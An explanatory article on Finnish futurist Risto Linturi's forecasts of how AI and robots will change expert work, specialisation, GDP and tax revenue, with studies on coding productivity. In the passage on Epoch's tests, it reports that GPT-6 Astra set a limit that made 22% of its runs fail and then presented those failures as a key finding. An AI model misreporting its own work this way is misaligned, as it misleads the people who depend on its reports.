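# Risto Linturi on AI, Work and the Finnish Economy

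## Who is Risto Linturi, and what did generative AI change in the forecasts?

Risto Linturi is a Finnish futurist and software entrepreneur who has written technology forecasts for the Finnish parliament since 2013. The forecasts cover twenty fields, from food production to political power, and one of these is work and income. Generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or speech on request, such as ChatGPT) arrived partway through the series. It raised Linturi's estimate of what machines will be able to do by the late 2030s and changed how Linturi and co-authors produce the forecasts. The economic argument changed much less, and most of it was already in print in 2020.

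### Fifty years of software

In *Tekoälyn ja tietotyön tulevaisuus* ("The future of AI and knowledge work"), a speech for the 25th anniversary of the IT company Netum on 1 September 2025, Linturi (2025) looked back on a career in programming. That career began around 1975, probably with Lunar Lander, a small game about landing on the Moon. As a student, Linturi punched one program onto cards before teletype terminals made the cards unnecessary.

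Systems designer was the prestigious job in those years. Designers mapped an organisation's information needs, redefined its jobs and specified its software in enough detail for a programmer to write it in Cobol or Fortran. Linturi went on to teach systems design and programming, lead projects and develop programming methods. That background explains much of Linturi's later advice on AI. Linturi holds that companies will profit from AI only if they reorganise work around it, as they had to do for computer systems in the 1970s.

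Linturi's business record is mixed. Around the dot-com crash of 2000, Linturi had an AI company, Gurusoft, which failed to win customers, and a virtual-world project, Virtual Helsinki, which had once looked promising but no longer did. More recently, Linturi and Kari Angeria wrote a short book, *Elämän tarkoitus ja tekoäly* ("The meaning of life and AI"), about what people and society are for once machines do the work better. Linturi still builds software, and in 2025 did so by vibe coding, which means describing what you want in ordinary language and having an AI model write the code.

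### How the parliamentary forecasts work

The Committee for the Future is a standing committee of the Finnish parliament that studies long-term change and commissions foresight reports. In 2012 it decided to develop its own forecasting method, the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), and Linturi became the main developer. Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2013) published the first round in *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("A hundred new opportunities for Finland"), which came out in English as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (2014). Linturi (2016) was the sole author of *Technological change 2013–2016*, which reviewed how the technologies had developed since.

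The second full round followed in 2018. In its English edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, Linturi and Kuusi (2019) set out to identify one hundred legislative objectives and one hundred new professions alongside the hundred technologies. The 2018 round therefore treated automation partly as a source of occupations that Finland should prepare for. According to the parliament's summary, which appears in The Dialogue's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, several of the technologies would each affect organisations and daily life more by 2037 than the internet and smartphones had.

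Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, set out the method in a journal article in 2022 and gave its main use as long-term policy evaluation and design. The fullest step-by-step account is in Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, a report of which Linturi is one of five authors. A full round goes roughly like this:

1. Volunteers collect news of technical advances. In 2018 they did so in a Facebook group with over 2,000 members.
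2. Analysts sort the material into one hundred technologies, each defined by a bottleneck it would remove. For drones in 2018 the bottleneck was flight time and payload.
3. They rate each technology's maturity from 1 (someone has shown that it is possible in theory) to 7 (competing products are reaching customers).
4. They divide society into 20 "value creation networks", such as health care, logistics, or work and income. For each one they describe a goal, the incumbent regime (the present way of reaching it) and the challenger regime (the rival way they expect to grow as technologies mature).
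5. For every pairing of a technology with a network, 2,000 in all, they write sentence-long ideas about possible effects, known as weak signals, and award 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 points.
6. They add up each technology's points and multiply by its maturity. People who know the fields then check the results, and the analysts draw out questions for policy.

The score is therefore maturity × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀), where each s is the technology's points in one network.

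The "Work and income" network shows what goes into those points. Its goal is to let people secure their own and their families' well-being by earning, saving and having a say in society. Under the incumbent regime, they do this through specialised paid jobs in hierarchical organisations. These jobs are tied to large-scale production and heavily taxed. Under the challenger regime, AI and robots give almost anyone the tools and expertise for productive work. Differences in productivity shrink, and people pick up occasional work through online platforms and make more of their own goods, energy and food.

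To earn ten points, a technology must transform how the network reaches its goal. In a society of about five million people, it must also be worth more than €1 billion a year or affect the weekly lives of hundreds of thousands. Humanoid robots (two-legged robots with hands that can work in places and with tools made for people) scored ten here in 2025, at maturity 5, which added 50 to their total. At maturity 3, where robots stood in 2018, the same ten points would have added 30. A technology's score can thus rise by two thirds because products got closer to market, even if nobody has changed their view of its effects on society.

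The challenger regime is what Björkroth and colleagues call a "theoretical future reference point", not a prediction. It is the direction in which things would move if individual choices, markets and strong political interests shaped the future and policy did not change course. Linturi states fewer such conditions in his speeches.

### What Linturi wrote about work in 2020

Two years before ChatGPT, Linturi (2020) examined how each of the 2018 round's visions for 2037 would help or hinder the United Nations' 17 sustainable development goals. *Kohti parempaa tulevaisuutta!* appeared in English as the Committee for the Future's *Towards A Better Future*. Linturi wrote it alone, so it is a better baseline for Linturi's views than the co-authored volumes.

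In the automation chapter, autonomous robots and AI services take over many tasks that only people could do before, such as driving, designing and making customised goods, monitoring health, and recognising and classifying things as experts do. Linturi thought machine translation between major languages already matched an average rough professional translation. Falling labour costs would change methods as well as prices. For example, farmers could give up herbicides and go back to weeding, with robots doing the work.

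The robots in this vision could read emotions but still lacked a sense of human meaning and the general intelligence "that many call common sense". The vision did not require strong AI, only that principles already working in research laboratories be combined in commercial products. Linturi gave no job figures in the chapter and wrote that it was unclear how fast, and how far, the new possibilities would create new work. He considered exclusion and mental health problems likely.

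The chapter on work and income has the argument that Linturi now calls the "minä ite" ("do it myself") economy, in which people make or do for themselves what they used to buy from specialists. It runs in three steps:

- AI and free teaching material narrow the differences in skill between people, and flexible robots weaken the advantage of large-scale production.
- Specialising and trading therefore pay less than before, so people produce more for themselves or share within a community. Linturi's list included energy, food, medicines and clothes.
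- Paid work and the money economy shrink, and the state has less to redistribute.

Linturi saw the last step as a danger to people in welfare states who cannot provide for themselves, and warned that a more local economy could weaken women's position. The whole vision depended on looser regulation, for instance of intellectual property and of the qualifications legally required for certain jobs.

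The ranking in the same report is some evidence against the view that Linturi is selling this future. The twenty visions were scored on how broadly they could support the UN goals, and the scores ranged from 1.12 to 4.18. Automation of work came fifth, with 3.18. Work and income came near the bottom, with 1.35, and the committee called it the most contradictory vision of all in its foreword. The committee reasoned that self-sufficient people may escape poverty but also have fewer immediate reasons to care about common rules or about the environment beyond their own surroundings.

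### The GPT-3 book test

In the Netum speech, Linturi described "a kind of awakening" about four years earlier with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that generates text. This was around 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

As a test, Linturi gave GPT-3 a list of ten authors, including Tolkien, whose complete works Linturi had read and liked, and asked for ten more. Linturi already knew and had enjoyed five of the suggestions, and guessed that the others might be good too. Linturi then asked for five authors to avoid. GPT-3 listed five best-selling writers of soap operas and detective stories, explaining that they kept to simple set-ups, while the favourites built complex worlds that dealt with social questions.

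Linturi compared this with Amazon, which had masses of data on reading habits, including Linturi's ratings of an entire bookshelf. GPT-3 had only ten names to work from, yet Linturi judged its advice much better and concluded that Amazon's own data had become worthless. Linturi also said that general models often beat specially trained ones in medicine and in industrial image recognition. Firms still need their own data when they use AI, Linturi argued, but they no longer need large amounts of it to train AI, so small and medium-sized firms have a chance again.

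This is very little evidence for a claim about corporate strategy, because it is one reader's list, recalled four years later and judged by that same reader. The comparison also favors GPT-3, which got credit for suggesting five authors Linturi had already read. A bookshop that knows which books a customer has bought has little reason to recommend them again, so Amazon could hardly have scored the same way. Linturi did not say how the other five suggestions turned out. It is also unsurprising that half the suggestions were familiar, since the starting list included someone as famous as Tolkien, and anyone who knows the genre could name authors that Tolkien readers tend to know.

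GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people writing about books, so data still mattered. The anecdote better supports the argument that public text can sometimes replace one company's private records. That would lower a barrier for small firms, but also for their competitors, who can rent the same model. Linturi gave no figures for his examples from medicine and industry.

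### A language model inside the method

By the time of the speech, Linturi had also helped to use generative AI in RTI itself. The committee had wanted this for as long as the method had existed, because the old way took a lot of labour and depended heavily on particular people. It also hoped to transfer Linturi's expertise to a research institution. A team at the University of Turku took on the pilot, which covered only one technology, humanoid robots, and Linturi was the supervising researcher.

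Björkroth and colleagues used language models mainly for three tasks. The first was to condense the 2018 descriptions of the 20 networks. The model kept mixing up goals ("transport people") with qualities ("comfortably, safely"), so the researchers had to rework their instructions until it separated the two.

Second, models generated the weak signals. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 descriptions of humanoid robots and one network, and asked how the robots could promote the network's goal and values. They made the same request twice, in separate conversations. Almost all the answers were positive, so they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet do a third pass to find what was missing, especially risks and harms. For work and income, the first pass produced 7 signals, the second 8 and the third 30.

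Third, Claude awarded the points. The researchers had to intervene here too, because Claude tended to add up different kinds of impact where the criteria called for one overall judgement.

The team concluded that a carefully guided model had found impacts more comprehensively than experts had in earlier rounds, and that its scores nearly matched the researchers' own. There are reasons to discount the first claim. The experts of 2018 had to cover a hundred technologies, while the models covered one. The researchers judged the output themselves, without the outside review that a full round includes. They also deliberately left in doubtful items to show readers what the models produce. Some of the breadth is repetition. For example, strain on the power grid from charging robots appears under remote impact, automation of work, and work and income. The team also suggested that GPT was more reluctant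 than Claude to produce dark scenarios, but the two models were given different requests, so it is unclear whether the model or the request explains the difference.

People still made the decisions that shaped the forecasts. Two researchers gathered the facts about robot makers without AI. The team designed and tested the prompts, chose the policy themes and checked the text. Linturi, as supervising researcher, wrote the description of humanoid robots that went into the prompts, including the assumption that in 20 years one would cost €20,000–30,000 in today's money. The models could work out the consequences of that description but were never asked whether it was right, so the method still depended on one person for its most important input.

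In *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to all one hundred technologies. They designed the appendices, more than 2,000 pages, mainly for AI systems to read, and Linturi built a customised chatbot, RTI-GPT, to answer questions about them. The authors warn that the quality of answers varies with the model, even with identical data and instructions. RTI-GPT's answers are generated text, not statements of Linturi's opinion.

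### What changed between 2020 and 2025

The clearest change is in what Linturi expects machines to be able to do. The 2020 report describes robots of the late 2030s as lacking common sense, while the 2025 pilot describes robots of the same period as able to generalise knowledge and skills and pursue goals without detailed instructions. Both could be true, since a robot might do a task well without grasping what it means to anyone. But by the Netum speech, Linturi expected AI and humanoid robots to do nearly all present jobs better than people before today's newborns finish school, which goes well beyond anything in the 2020 chapters.

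The view of data also seems to have reversed. Linturi linked the 2020 visions to a hundred technologies, including "training materials for AI expert applications", which suggests that special training data then looked like a bottleneck. In 2025 he said it no longer was one. The role of online volunteers has shrunk too. In 2020, they were to help wherever AI could not give advice, and more than 3,000 of them were collecting news for RTI. The 2025 team proposed that AI could collect the news instead.

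In both the 2020 and 2025 forecasts, cheap expertise leads people to do more for themselves, so trade shrinks and tax revenue falls. The political worry also remained, having appeared in the 2020 report as a warning that robots could make despotic rule easier. Linturi had identified the technology underlying ChatGPT before its release, since neural networks and deep learning ranked highest for disruptive potential in the 2018 round.

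It is harder to say how much of the shift came from generative AI. Robots moved from maturity 3 to maturity 5 between 2018 and 2025, which would have raised expectations by itself, and people tend to make bolder statements in an anniversary speech than in a report to parliament. The evidence for GPT-3 as the turning point is Linturi's own recollection from 2025. The 2025 pilot's text on work and income doesn't help date the change either, because a language model rewrote it from the 2018 original, under instructions to remove every reference to Finland.

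## How does Linturi expect AI to change expert work?

Linturi expects AI to do much of the detailed work that experts do now, leaving them to decide what to make and to check the result. He made this argument in the Netum speech of September 2025, starting with software, the profession he knows best, and then discussing management, law and advertising.

### The return of the systems designer

In Linturi's account, coders in the 1970s ranked just above card punchers and below systems designers. Teletype terminals made the computer-room operators redundant, but the designers kept their position because they analysed how information moved through a whole organisation. They lost that position because of software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs can use. By 2000, a company that wanted something slightly different from what a library offered could easily pay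 tens of times more to write its own version. New programs also had to fit with old ones. The most valuable person was now the "full-stack" coder, who could build every layer of a system and knew which libraries to use.

Linturi believes AI is reversing this order. Models can supply knowledge of libraries and programming languages, so developers gain less from having it themselves. People who can describe precisely what a system should do and how its parts fit together, as systems designers did, are harder to find. Linturi also expects the systems designer's job to grow. Until now, different people have built administrative software and the software that reads sensors and controls machines, and the two kinds of software often communicate badly. He expects them to merge. For example, one system might take the order for a car, run it as a taxi when its owner doesn't need it, and supervise its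 driving.

One objection to this comes from the same history. Designers in the 1970s used the "waterfall" model, in which analysis, design, coding and testing follow one another, but by 2000 Scrum and other agile methods were challenging it. A detailed specification is of little use if the customer's wishes change before the code is ready. Linturi in effect replies that a specification no longer has to stay fixed, because an AI model can revise it and then rewrite the code to match.

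The Finnish industry association Teknologiateollisuus expects a similar shift. In *Tekoälyn vaikutukset työhön ja osaamiseen teknologiateollisuudessa* ("The effects of AI on work and skills in the technology industry"), it predicted in 2026 that engineers will spend less time producing solutions and more time defining problems and acceptance criteria, directing AI and judging what it produces.

### Ten thousand lines in one summer

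Linturi tested the idea himself in the spring of 2025 by asking new language models to program draughts, chess, Yatzy and some games of his own. He found that their work went off track once the code or the conversation grew too long. He compared the models to a pack of eager juniors, and the vibe coder to a shepherd moving a flock from pen to pen. A serious project would need more structure.

In early June, Linturi began one. He built it like this:

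1. He decided that no part of the program should be larger than a model could understand fairly reliably, and that it should be possible to test each part separately.
2. He gave these rules to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that carries out long investigations, along with the sales brochure that had won over the project's funders. He called it his chief designer. Together they produced a specification of the program's parts, the connections between them and the main technical components.
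3. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the code. It read the same specification files before every task, and changed them when he asked.
4. Deep Research gave the code a thorough check every week and helped with the hardest problems.

By the end of August, the project's participants had a prototype of about 10,000 lines, including tests. Linturi said there had been problems but that the project as a whole had stayed under control.

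The experiment shows that in 2025 one person could specify a working prototype and leave the coding to AI. It is much weaker evidence about the profession. Linturi's background made him about as good a supervisor as Codex could have had, and he did not report how many errors turned up, how many hours he spent or what a human team would have needed. The prototype was also small, at ten thousand lines of code, compared with about 6.5 million at the company in the largest case study below.

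### Why AI may improvise only the interface

The structure came from the three-tier model, which Linturi had taught in the 1990s. It separates a program into the user interface, the business logic (the rules by which the organisation works) and the stored data. Each part within these tiers hides its internal workings, connects to the others in clearly defined ways and keeps its own information consistent. An AI model can then change one part without needing the details of all the others.

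Linturi would let AI generate the top tier as needed, even at a single user's request. Systems and business professionals would remain responsible for the two lower tiers. He cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as predicting that applications will disappear and that AI will create interfaces on the fly but will not improvise business logic or databases.

Errors in the lower tiers spread and accumulate, while a display error usually disappears once somebody fixes it. With a bank account, for example, one customer may want the balance as a chart and another may want to hear it spoken, and it does little harm if the AI picks an ugly chart. But the rule for calculating interest has to be the same for everybody, and tomorrow's balance depends on today's being right. The division is less clear in practice, since an interface that shows the wrong account or hides a fee can also cost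 people money. Linturi also had Codex write his business logic, but he did not let AI change the rules while the program was running.

### More code, and somewhat more software

If writing code is becoming easier but the rest of software development is not, programmers' output should grow most in the amount of code they write and less at later stages. Two studies from 2026 are consistent with this.

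The larger one is by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

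| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes put forward for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose both inputs start at 1 and matter equally:

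output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, as long as human effort stays the same.

That supports Linturi's view that writing code is no longer the main constraint, but it does not show that specification is. The bottlenecks Demirer and colleagues have in mind are mostly later steps, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use, which is where the systems designer used to work.

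The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their cautious main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Two other estimators gave an average effect of adoption of only 14–18%, with weak statistical support, though these probably understate a gain that grows with use.

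Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. In his experiment, Linturi started from nothing and designed every part for an AI reader, while most organisations have old systems that were not designed that way. Managers gained the most, at about 86%. There were only 42 of them and many had written little code before, but the result is what you would expect if AI helps people who know what they want and have not kept up with the technical details.

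### A gifted junior needs an organisation

Many people told Linturi that AI was useless for anything important because it makes mistakes. He answered that accountants make mistakes too, which is why we have double-entry bookkeeping and auditing. Because generative AI is flexible and makes mistakes as people do, Linturi wants organisations to treat it as a worker whose output is checked. He wants them to divide tasks anew between people and AI and make human checking part of a managed process. In his view, many Finnish organisations thought they had AI because they had bought licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and let everybody use it as they liked, but they had not done this systems work.

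The bookkeeping comparison is a good one, and it also holds for the limits of double entry. Double entry catches mistakes because each transaction appears in two places and the totals must agree. But someone who misunderstands a transaction will enter the same wrong amount twice, and the books will still balance. Tests do a similar job for code, but if one model writes both the program and its tests from the same misreading of the specification, the tests will pass.

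At the company in the 2026 case study, checking changed in a different direction from the one Linturi recommends. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. According to He and colleagues, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the reversal rate is a crude measure because it misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain in five years.

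The same case counts somewhat against Linturi's complaint about licences. The firm set a target, paid for tools without usage limits and encouraged people to experiment. Output rose by around 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with practice, reaching about double after nine months. So individual use can raise output a lot, at least in software and at a firm this enthusiastic. Output was measured in pull requests, not income, so it is unclear whether the firm became more profitable.

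The evidence on that point is more favourable to Linturi, though thin. Mähönen (2025), in *Miten tekoäly vaikuttaa työmarkkinoihin lähitulevaisuudessa?* ("How will AI affect the labour market in the near future?"), cites a preliminary MIT report in which 95% of organisations that had invested in AI had so far gained nothing financially. Demirer also blames work processes from before AI. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move people towards the late stages where work piles up. This is close to what Linturi recommends, but Demirer infers it from the results. The study did not compare firms that had reorganised with firms that had not.

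Linturi rated the best models of September 2025 as gifted juniors who still needed supervision, and called the range of tasks they could handle bewildering. That rating is more than a year old, a long time in this field. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at the company above were labeled as AI's work.

The research group Epoch AI has since tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. They had one attempt and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one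 experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

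"Supervised" therefore still fits, but "junior" is now less accurate because it suggests the same level of skill at every task. A human junior who can write a program in an afternoon can usually also tell that an experiment has broken. The ranking of models also varies by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in a November test of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. Epoch tested models without any help, whereas Linturi recommends using them with human help. A model that meets 82% of the requirements alone could be very useful to someone who can spot the 18% it misses.

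### Directors, lawyers and copywriters

The program that Linturi built in the summer of 2025 does part of a development director's job. The user enters an organisation's underused strengths, and the program has AI search for changes in the world that make each strength more valuable and for needs that the strength could meet. It then produces a business analysis of several dozen pages, covering the market, competitors, regulation, risks, costs and expected return. Linturi said that the program does not entirely replace the director and that its output is unreliable, though he added that nothing is ever reliable. He also said that a user could send the analysis to investors and read it only if they provided the money.

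That may have been a joke, but it shows how writers leave the checking to the reader when checking takes more work than writing. Linturi concluded that once anyone can produce a good investment memo in an hour, the memos are worth nothing, and the valuable skill is getting somebody to read one.

The app market already looks much like this. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them. Still, Linturi's conclusion goes too far. A memo stops impressing investors when everybody has one, partly because it no longer proves that someone thought the idea worth weeks of effort. But it can still help its owner decide whether to go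 ahead, however many other people have one.

Linturi also said that as an entrepreneur he no longer needs lawyers or an advertising agency, because it is easier to explain things to AI. This is the do-it-yourself economy applied to professional services. A study described by Mähönen gives some support for this in advertising. It found that generative AI had affected translators and copywriters most, though the effects were still small. Demand fell for routine commissions such as translations, advertisements and web pages, but seemed to grow for creative writing.

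Linturi's own rule about supervision makes law a harder case. He can supervise Codex because he knows what good software looks like, but an entrepreneur without legal training may not notice a gap in a contract until there is a dispute. *Generatiivisen tekoälyn vaikutuksista* ("On the effects of generative AI"; Kauhanen, Pajarinen and Rouvinen, 2023) describes an early experiment in which law students took exams with AI. It helped with multiple-choice questions but not with essays, and while the weakest students gained most, the best ones did worse than without it. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI knows the law today, but it is still difficult to judge advice in a field you don't know.

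Linturi's own expertise is also available as a product. *Engage in a Conversation with AI-Risto*, from Avatars Intelligence, presents a chatbot trained on material that Linturi has gathered over more than 20 years. Users can ask it for long-range technology forecasts or about how AI will affect their industry. Its language model has data up to October 2023, and a separate knowledge base contains newer information. AI-Risto's answers, like RTI-GPT's, are not evidence of what Linturi thinks. The product is also a test of the memo argument, because if general models can already discuss the future of work with anyone for next to nothing, the business depends on customers wanting Linturi's material in particular.

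### Jobs in exposed occupations

If AI is doing more of the experts' work, their employment and pay should eventually reflect it. Two estimates put the share of people in Finland exposed to AI at 19%, but they measure different things.

In 2023, Kauhanen and colleagues at the economic research institute Etla applied an American method to Finnish occupations. They found that 19% of workers were in occupations where generative AI could significantly affect at least half of the working time. The affected share was at least a fifth for 68% of workers and at least four fifths for only 2%. These figures measure what is technically possible and do not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them.

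Renault (2026) tried to make that separation in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund. Renault scored occupations on how far AI's abilities overlap with those the job requires, and on how far features such as responsibility and face-to-face communication protect the worker. About 39% of Finnish workers had high exposure and high protection, so AI should mostly help them. Another 19% had high exposure and low protection. This group includes software developers, finance professionals and secretaries, and it makes up nearly a quarter of private-sector workers but a tenth of public-sector workers. "High" only means above the median occupation, so the method would put some jobs in the group with high exposure and low protection however weak AI was.

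Actual losses have been hard to find. Etla found in 2024 that pay had risen faster in exposed occupations than in others, with no difference in employment, according to Mähönen, a specialist at Finland's employment ministry. Teknologiateollisuus says Etla again found no decline in exposed occupations when it studied young people in 2025. In a September 2025 survey, technology companies expected to need 140,000 new experts within ten years, about half of them because of growth, which would be largest in IT.

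All this evidence predates most of the rise in AI-written code at the company that He and colleagues studied, and Teknologiateollisuus notes that the newest generation of AI tools was not yet in use at the time of its survey. Mähönen expects replacement to grow stronger and thinks it may well outweigh the benefits to workers in the medium term. The Finnish figures are fair evidence that AI had not destroyed expert jobs by 2025, but Linturi did not claim that it had. They don't show what will happen when agents do most of the coding.

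AI may affect beginners first. In the international research that Mähönen reviews, the growing parts of IT mainly need experienced people. Renault cites American evidence of falling employment among early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, including software development. If AI does junior work, employers have less reason to hire juniors, yet they will need people with enough experience to supervise it. Teknologiateollisuus leaves it to companies to work out what the new entry-level jobs should be. Linturi did not address this question in the speech.

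## What does Linturi think AI and robots will do to the economy?

Linturi expects AI to let people do and have more, but to shrink the economy that statisticians measure and the state taxes. Economists who study AI usually ask how much faster it will make the economy grow. Linturi also expects robots to make labour so cheap that firms without them cannot compete. He bases both claims on arithmetic that is easy to check.

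### Smith, Simon and the end of specialising

Linturi began his Netum speech with Adam Smith, who attributed productivity to specialisation and exchange. Smith's example, from 1776, was a workshop in which ten people split pin-making into small steps and made about 48,000 pins a day. An untrained person working alone could not have made 20.

Linturi then turned to Herbert Simon, the American economist known for "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions with limited knowledge and limited ability to reason. According to Linturi, Simon showed this to be the main reason people specialise, since nobody can learn everything. Linturi argued that AI does not have that limit, and that when one AI learns something, all of them do. Someone with AI therefore becomes "all-skilled" and has less reason to pay a specialist.

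Linturi's point about copying is sound. AI systems have limits too, but a skill that one robot has learned can be copied to a million others for almost nothing, while every human painter has to learn it separately. The account of specialisation is too narrow, because Smith also attributed its benefits to practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and machinery. AI can give a household a steelworker's knowledge but not a blast furnace. The do-it-yourself economy should therefore spread first where tools are cheap and mistakes are easy to fix, as with painting, advertisements and small programs.

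### The mason and the painter

Linturi begins with an example without AI, in which a mason and a painter are each building a house. It would make sense for the mason to build the painter's fireplace and for the painter to paint the mason's walls. But the mason needs three to four hours' take-home pay to buy one hour of the painter's work. He is better off painting his own walls even if he takes three times as long, and the painter ends up building his own fireplace.

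Take the midpoint, 3.5, and a job that takes a painter 10 hours. The mason must work 35 hours to pay for it, or he can paint for 30 hours. The general rule is:

do it yourself if (your hours ÷ the specialist's hours) < (price of the specialist's hour ÷ your net hourly wage)

A multiple between three and four is plausible, and a large part of it is the tax wedge, the gap between what a buyer pays for an hour of work and what the worker keeps. In Finland, income tax and social contributions take a little over 40% of what an employer spends on an average single worker, so the worker keeps about €57 of every €100. Value added tax (VAT) of 25.5% raises the customer's bill from €100 to €125.50, which is 2.2 times what the worker keeps. The rest of the 3.5 has to come from the firm's overheads, travel, unbilled hours and profit, or from higher tax on the mason's extra earnings.

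Finland also has a household tax credit meant to counter this effect. Under the 2025 rules, it refunds 35% of the labour cost of work in the home, less €150, up to €1,600 a year per person. It does not cover new houses, so it would not help Linturi's pair, but it can help someone repainting an old house. The table assumes that the painter charges €50 an hour including VAT and that the mason always takes three times as long as a painter working without a robot.

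| Case | Hours of paid work to buy the job | Hours to do it yourself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-hour job, ratio 3.5 | 35 | 30 |
| 10-hour job, ratio 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 100-hour repaint, ratio 3.5, with the tax credit | 238 | 300 |
| 10-hour job that a robot cuts to 5 billed hours, ratio 3.5 | 17.5 | 30 |

At the low end of Linturi's range, the mason gains nothing by painting. The credit reverses the result for the big repaint but is worth only €25 on a 10-hour job, so his argument works best for small jobs.

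The last row matters most for AI. Linturi assumes that AI speeds up the amateur, but it can also speed up the professional. If both become twice as fast, the choice between them does not change. The do-it-yourself economy grows only if AI helps amateurs more than professionals. That is likely where amateurs mainly lacked knowledge, and less likely where professionals own better equipment.

### Would the economy shrink?

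Linturi concluded that exchange will decline, and the economy and tax revenue will shrink with it. If a mason paints his own walls instead of hiring a painter for a 10-hour job, the €500 he would have paid disappears from gross domestic product (GDP), because GDP doesn't count unpaid work at home. The state loses about €100 in VAT, plus the tax on the painter's wages. If the mason would have worked 35 extra hours to pay the bill, the state also loses the tax on those wages.

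Whether anyone is worse off depends on why the mason paints his own walls. In Linturi's example, taxes and overheads push him into spending 30 hours on a job that takes a painter 10. This saves him five hours compared with earning the money to pay a painter, but it is a poor use of a mason, and it happened long before AI. If AI guidance and a good spraying machine let him finish in 12 hours instead, GDP would lose the same €500, but he would have his painted walls and 23 more free hours than if he had earned the money. GDP would then fall while living standards rose. Linturi moves from the wasteful case to the useful one without distinguishing them.

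GDP may not fall, because if the mason paints in his spare time and keeps his paid hours, he can spend the €500 on something else. Washing machines moved laundry from paid laundresses into the home, and the measured economy kept growing because people bought other things. Linturi's conclusion holds only if people also work less and spend less overall.

Hyytinen (2025), in *Mitä tekoäly ja sen kehitys merkitsevät taloudelle ja tutkimukselle?* ("What do AI and its development mean for the economy and research?"), gives the case for faster growth. Growth depends on new ideas, whose supply has depended on a limited number of researchers. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, which language models are good at producing. If AI can automate part of the search for ideas, it removes or loosens that limit. Hyytinen, an economics professor at Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, borrows an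 older phrase to describe AI as an invention of a method of inventing.

Hyytinen cites a 2025 growth model by an economist named Kuusi (not Osmo Kuusi, Linturi's co-author). In its baseline scenarios, adopting AI adds just under half a percentage point a year to Finnish growth over ten years, which would make the economy about 5% larger by then than it would otherwise have been. Hyytinen adds that such estimates vary widely with their assumptions. He also ended with doubts about how fast models would keep improving, partly because GPT-5 had disappointed people in August 2025, but newer models have made those doubts outdated.

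To cancel a gain of that size, Finns would have to move production worth about 5% of GDP, or some €14 billion a year, from the market into their own homes within ten years. Linturi does not estimate how much they will move. Hyytinen therefore has the better case on growth for the next decade, though neither can say much about the 2040s.

Linturi's worry about tax revenue is stronger than his worry about GDP, because it does not depend on people doing more work themselves, such as painting their own walls. Finland taxes wages heavily. If robots and AI shift income from wages to the owners of machines, and some of those owners are abroad, revenue can fall while GDP rises. Others in Finland had raised the issue before generative AI. In *Digitalization of Global Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2018), Watanabe and Ilmola expected digitalisation, platforms and AI to change how the public sector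 is funded.

### A robot for €1 an hour

Linturi said in a talk at an industry event that a capable humanoid robot may cost only €20,000 and work for €1 an hour, according to the Finnish electronics news site ETN. He said companies that do not use such robots would then have staff costs five times too high. He expected robots to have a major effect on industry within five years.

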